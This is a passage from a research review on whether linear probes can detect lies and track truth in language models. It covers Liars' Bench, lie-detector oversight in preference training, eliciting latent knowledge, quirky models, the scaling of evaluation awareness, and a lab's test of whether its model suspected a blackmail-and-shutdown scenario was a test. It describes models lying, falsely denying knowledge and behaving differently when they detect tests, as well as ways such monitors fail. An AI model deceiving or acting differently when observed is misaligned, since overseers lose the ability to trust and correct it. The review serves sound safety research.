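A probe can also score well by recognising the wording of lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) examines this with Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models. In one of its datasets, models falsely deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. For Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies are such denials, so a rule that flags every denial of knowledge has an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

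The benchmark's probe, trained on honest and deceptive instructions and read at layer 20, had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies. A similar probe at the middle layer ranked them well, so even at 70 billion parameters, a poor choice of layer can reverse the ranking. But at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers, the middle-layer probe caught none of the lies.

To hold the wording fixed, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers that all consist of the sentence "I do not know the answer." They then built a *knowledge direction*. They asked the model 60 general questions that it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, and inserted the same denials after every question. The direction is

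v = μ(answer known) − μ(answer unknowable),

where each μ is an average activation over the inserted denials. It separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth.

They also tested a direction that separates deceptive from honest role-play. In the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, it transferred between datasets better than probes trained on a single dataset, but it failed in Qwen. The Llama and Qwen models have 70 and 72 billion parameters, and the other two have fewer than 30 billion, so size doesn't explain which models it works on. At thresholds that flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

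### Lie detectors in preference training

A detector can also help train a model to be honest. In preference training, a model learns from judgements about which of two responses is better, and a judge who misses lies may reward them. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* uses a linear probe to decide which responses need a more reliable judge. Each pair contains a truthful and a deceptive response, and the simulated judges choose the truthful one with probability

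P(truth) = exp(R(truth)) / [exp(R(truth)) + exp(R(lie))].

The reward R is 1 for a truthful response, 2 for a lie that the probe misses and −1 for a lie that it flags. The judges therefore prefer the lie 73% of the time if the probe misses it and 12% if the probe flags it.

The researchers set the probe to catch 99% of the lies in the training data. After training, 34% of all responses from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model were deceptive and unflagged, compared with 14% for the 405-billion-parameter one. These rates can exceed 1% because the trained models write new responses that differ from the training data, and because the final test used a separate threshold of 99.9%. The decline with model size is statistically reliable when the probe catches at least 80% of the training lies, even excluding the 405-billion-parameter model. Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters showed a noisier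 version of the same trend.

Better detection probably accounts for only part of the drop from 34% to 14%, since the probes had AUROCs above 0.98 at every size. Larger models were also less deceptive before the final stage of training, and this earlier level of deception predicted the outcome about as well as how strongly the learned reward favoured unflagged lies. The drop therefore measures how well the whole procedure scales, and isn't direct evidence that larger models encode truth more clearly.

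The probe's false-positive rate depends heavily on its training data. FAR.AI's summary of *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* gives the rates for probes that catch 90% of lies. The last column adds the share of flagged responses that would be lies if 1% of all responses were lies.

| Model | Probe's training data | Honest responses flagged | Flagged responses that are lies |
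|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | same dataset | 0.3% | 75% |
| Llama 70B | MASK | 3.7% | 20% |
| Llama 70B | simple true/false statements | 14% | 6% |
| Qwen 32B | same dataset | 1.9% | 32% |
| Qwen 32B | MASK | 43–67% | 1–2% |

The third row is the most direct test of whether a truth probe can catch lies. Its training data are 612 plain statements like those Marks and Tegmark used. In Llama 70B, a direction learned from these statements carries over to deceptive answers in realistic conversations, but at this rate of lying, 94% of its alarms would be false. The source of the text also matters. A probe trained on responses written by other models and applied to Llama-3.1-8B's own responses flagged more than half of the truthful ones at high detection rates.

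## What the trends predict for models that know more than people

Truth probes would be most useful on statements that people can't check. The case for expecting them to work there extrapolates from today's results. It has four premises:

- As models grow, truth becomes more linear in their activations, and one direction serves more topics.
- This trend continues in models that know more than people.
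- A probe trained on checkable statements finds the truth direction, not another direction that fits the same labels.
- That direction still separates true from false on uncheckable statements, even when the model's own answer is false.

If all four hold, researchers could train a probe on simple facts and use it to extract a model's knowledge about questions that people can't answer. More cautiously, Bao and colleagues consider probing a promising way to extract knowledge from models, because their probes generalised reasonably well from limited labels.

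The evidence so far partly supports the premise about linearity and generality. Probes usually separate familiar kinds of statement better in the larger models of a family, but the evidence on transfer between topics comes mainly from three Llama 2 models. Testing more model sizes would help, but people know the answers in all of these tests. Even if a probe transferred to many new topics, the tests would not show how it performs where people are mistaken.

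### Truth and what people believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how to make a model report facts it has worked out but people can't see. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and one part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture, so that a person watching the video still sees a diamond. To forecast that video accurately, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere, because the tampering determines what the video shows.

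The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state, but they can label only the cases that people fully understand. Two kinds of reporter would fit those labels. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has computed into human terms, while a *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
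|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails | yes | yes | yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | no | no | no |
| The thief takes it and fakes the video | no | no | yes |

The labelled data contain only cases like the first two rows, so both reporters have the same training loss unless some labels are wrong. Mistakes in the labels give the human simulator a lower loss. If people get 10 of 1,000 labels wrong, the direct translator disagrees with the labels 10 times, while the human simulator reproduces every mistake.

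A linear probe is much simpler than this reporter. It can't compute what a person would believe, so it can act as a human simulator only if the model already represents human beliefs linearly. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent such beliefs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, notes that contrast-consistent search may find them instead of the model's own knowledge.

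A small example shows how a probe could go wrong. Let t be +1 if the model represents a statement as true and −1 if it represents it as false. Let b be +1 if the model represents people as believing the statement and −1 if not. Suppose that human belief has the larger effect on the activation:

x = (t, 2b).

On checkable statements t and b are equal, so true statements lie at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2). The mass-mean direction is (2, 4), and logistic regression would settle on the same line. Both probes are perfect on these statements. Now take a true statement that people reject. Its activation is (1, −2), and its score is

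2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6,

so the probe calls it false. A false statement that people accept scores +6. The direction (1, 0) would get both right, but nothing in the training data favours it.

A larger model doesn't necessarily solve this. If both features double in strength, the probe makes the same mistakes. If only the truth feature becomes stronger and x is (3t, 2b), the direction is (6, 4). The true statement that people reject then scores 18 − 8 = 10, so the probe works. The probe's success therefore depends on whether the truth feature becomes stronger than the human-belief feature, which a test on checkable statements can't show.

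Researchers solved a similar problem with negation by adding negated statements to the training data. To separate truth from what people believe, they would need correctly labelled statements that people get wrong. Experts can label some statements about popular misconceptions, but those labels don't separate truth from what experts believe.

Another approach is to reward reporters that are unlikely to be human simulators. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding answers that depend more on the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses this state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers vary with the state but don't reveal what the predictor knows.

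### "Quirky" models

Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, ran the experiment closest to this case. They trained models to answer wrongly in one context and correctly in another. Each prompt contains an addition equation and a name. The model learns to judge the equation correctly when the name is Alice, but to accept only totals whose first digit is one too high when the name is Bob. With Bob, it therefore calls "3 + 29 = 32" false and "3 + 29 = 42" true.

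They fine-tuned six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, as well as Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model had three versions: one trained on prompts with the name before the sum, one on prompts with the name after it, and one on a mixture of 13 wordings. Sums are easy if the shorter number has at most two digits and hard if it has at least four.

In the main test, the researchers trained probes on Alice's easy sums and tested them on Bob's hard sums, using the correct answers as labels. This tested whether the probes still worked when the questions were harder and the model was answering wrongly. A third of the incorrect sums fit Bob's rule. A probe that tracked only Bob's verdict would rank that third above every correct sum and score the other incorrect sums the same as the correct ones, for an AUROC of ½ × ⅔ = 0.33.

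The mass-mean probes averaged 0.81 and the logistic regression probes 0.74, compared with 0.89 for the models' own answers to hard sums in Alice's contexts. The probes therefore recovered much of what the models could work out, even though the models' answers in Bob's contexts followed the wrong rule.

Questions can be harder in different ways. A longer addition uses the same procedure with more digits. Transfer was much worse when Poulis and colleagues added operations to their equations or cities to their lists, so success on longer sums is weak evidence about questions that need a different kind of reasoning.

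Which answer a probe tracked also depended on the layer. Probes trained on Alice's labels kept tracking the correct answer in Bob's contexts in the middle layers, but often switched to Bob's answer in later ones. Mallen and Belrose used the earliest layer where a probe achieved at least 95% of the best above-chance AUROC on the kind of data it was trained on, a rule that requires no labels from Bob's contexts.

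### The effect of size on the quirky models

The table gives AUROCs. The mass-mean columns show transfer from Alice's easy sums to Bob's hard ones, first averaged over the three prompt formats and then for the mixture of wordings alone.

| Model | Own answers, Alice's hard sums | Mass-mean, average | Mass-mean, mixed wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
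| Pythia-1.4B | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

Within Pythia, transfer improves up to 6.9 billion parameters and then levels off. Part of the gain comes from the models getting better at arithmetic, but the probes' scores also get closer to the models' own. With 0.5 subtracted from both, the average probe score is 76% of the model's score at 410 million parameters and 88% at 12 billion. Because the Pythia models share their training text, this is some of the best-controlled evidence that size helps, though it covers only one arithmetic task that the models learned through fine-tuning.

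The results for the two most capable models are less encouraging. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B classified Alice's hard sums perfectly, but the mass-mean probes scored only 0.60 and 0.64 on Bob's when the wordings were mixed. Logistic regression reached 0.81 on the same version of Llama-2-7B, so the activations held more information than the mass-mean probe extracted. Mallen and Belrose consider the mixture the most natural of the three formats. If a probe did as poorly on other capable models, it could miss most of the knowledge in them.

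Labels also mattered. Contrast-consistent search needs none, so in principle it can train directly on questions people can't answer. But its average score fell from 0.71 when trained on Alice's easy sums to 0.53, close to chance, when trained on every kind of sum from both contexts. Rival features had similarly misled label-free searches in other studies.

Mallen and Belrose also tried to flag Bob's contexts without using any examples of them. They recorded probe scores from every layer on Alice's easy sums, then measured how unusual each new set of scores was by comparison. This distinguished Bob's hard sums from Alice's with an average AUROC of at least 0.98 for every type of probe. But Bob's prompts also contain a different name, so the method may have partly detected the name rather than a wrong answer.

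### What the quirky models leave open

The labels in the main test are correct for both easy and hard sums, so the experiment can distinguish the truth from the model's output, but not from what a mistaken labeller would believe. Christiano and colleagues worry about this second case.

A reverse experiment comes closer to that worry. Probes trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts tended to keep following Bob's rule in Alice's contexts. So the models represented a mistaken person's verdict even when it was irrelevant to their answer, and probes trained on mistaken labels detected it. But fine-tuning had taught the models only two sets of beliefs, and Mallen and Belrose doubt that a model has the capacity to represent everyone's beliefs in every context.

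They also describe a failure that their setup can't detect. A model might always use a mechanism that doesn't track truth but happens to give correct answers wherever people can check. A probe trained on those answers would learn the wrong mechanism from the start.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that earlier datasets made both label-free methods and training on easy questions look too good. Their harder datasets contain features more prominent than truth, unequal numbers of true and false examples, or questions to which the model has no well-defined answer. No method did reliably well on any of the three, and combining methods helped only partly.

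Other researchers have tried alternatives to truth probes. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations, and could check the result because they had chosen the word. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model, rather than an external decoder, to report what the model knows.

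A better test would use questions that people often get wrong but whose answers are on record. For example, Wen and colleagues used blog posts whose author's gender people often misjudged. Researchers could train a probe on posts that people classify correctly and test it on posts that they get wrong. A probe that acts as a direct translator would do well on the test posts, and one that acts as a human simulator would do worse than chance. Repeating this at several model sizes would show whether probes track truth rather than human belief more often as models grow.

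### A power law that did not hold

The claim that the trend continues beyond today's models needs separate evidence. Research on how models represent whether they are being tested shows how easily a trend with size can mislead.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, studied 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They fitted a mass-mean probe to test-like and ordinary prompts, then used it to classify 400 prompts from another dataset. They concluded that the signal's strength follows a power law,

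|AUROC − 0.5| = c·Nᵏ,

where N is the number of parameters and c and k are constants. They suggested using this law to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen models from the fit because of earlier reports that Qwen had seen benchmark questions in training. The small Qwen models had unusually strong signals. The researchers included Gemma-3-27B, but it departed from the trend. The Llama 3.1 family contributed only two sizes. Changing the template that formats a conversation substantially changed the result for a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model.

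*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used a similar probe and the same test prompts, but covered more model sizes within families. The last column shows how accurately the models themselves answered when asked whether each prompt was a test.

| Model | AUROC, best layer | Relative depth of that layer | Accuracy when asked |
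|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
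| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 0.515 |

The signal falls steadily with size in Gemma 2 and moves up and down in Qwen2.5. The strongest signal comes from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. With 400 prompts, the sampling error of each AUROC is about 0.024, so the fall in Gemma 2 is much too large to be noise, but the difference between the two largest Qwen2.5 models could be noise.

Between the Qwen models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, the AUROC's distance from 0.5 rises from 0.211 to 0.292, which gives k = 0.18. A power law fitted to only these two models would predict an AUROC of 0.95 at 32 billion parameters, but the measured value is 0.73.

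Manek also checked whether Qwen had memorised the test prompts. The models couldn't complete partial prompts accurately, and they assigned the prompts lower probability than similar text, so simple memorisation is an unlikely explanation. Apart from Qwen, the two studies cover different model generations. Manek's results therefore don't overturn the pattern in the original 15 models, but they do show that it doesn't hold for every family.

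It isn't clear that either study measures awareness. Manek's best probe for Qwen2.5-14B seems to separate the prompts by vocabulary, as Garg's wording classifiers did with number comparisons. Its relative depth of 0.021 corresponds to the first of 48 layers, and Manek read the input to each layer, so the vectors at that point record only which tokens are present. This makes the result weak evidence for Manek's suggestion that larger models may represent test-like contexts more abstractly and make them readable in earlier layers.

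Most evidence on how generally models encode truth covers only two or three sizes per family, a weakness it shares with the original power law. The power law for truth judgement has more data points, from seven Qwen2.5 models, but it describes familiar kinds of statements, so it can't predict performance on questions where truth and human belief differ.

### Checking a detector without knowing what the model believes

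Researchers would have trouble proving the premises even if all of them were true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that testing a deception detector requires examples known to be deceptive or honest. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a model deliberately creates a false belief to achieve some outcome. They give three reasons why current examples may not qualify.

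A model may give a false answer as a learned reflex, for example if it was trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice.

The model may also be playing a role. One MASK prompt casts the model as an agent guarding secret documents who must tell the president whether they are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with descriptions of its posture and voice, as in a story. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts were realistic, the larger and newer ones generally described most of them as unconvincing. The labels may therefore be less reliable for more capable models, where a trend with size would be most informative.

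Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, it kept saying so when questioned. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt changed what the model believed about itself, then "I am Qwen" was an honest answer, and a detector that didn't flag it as dishonest was correct.

Examples of a model stating something it believes is false are easier to produce than examples of deception, and Smith and colleagues consider it promising to look for these falsehoods instead. This still requires knowing what the model believes, and Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because establishing a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection.

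Different lies may also have nothing in common inside the model, in which case a probe for lies could not generalise across them. Smith and colleagues use the example of a chess program to show that a regular pattern in behaviour need not have a single internal cause. The program may often play discovered attacks, where moving one piece opens an attack by another, without any internal feature for them. Each move could result from searching through possible continuations. A truth direction could provide a common signal for lies, but only if it is active in all of them.

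Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether a detector works on strategic deception, though they don't predict that detectors will fail to generalise. Without such a test, a probe's warning gives a developer weak grounds for delaying a release. The warning could still prompt further investigation, and Mallen and Belrose note that even an unreliable probe is useful if its errors differ from those of other checks.

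### Reports on laboratories' own models

Some of the results that leading laboratories have published on their own models concern whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes experiments that suppress the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness and then test it for deception and sycophancy. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, suppressing that recognition may reveal how it would otherwise behave.

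Anthropic has also used a tool in which one component describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4.6 in a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The model refused on ethical grounds and never mentioned a test in its visible reasoning, but the tool's descriptions suggested that its activations contained a suspicion of being tested. However, the tool is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, so a plausible description may still be wrong about what an activation represents.

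The evidence on lie probes is less encouraging. Cooney and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and others in which Apollo-style probes performed poorly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because this result comes from a single model, we can't tell whether the model's capability, its training or the choice of test was responsible.
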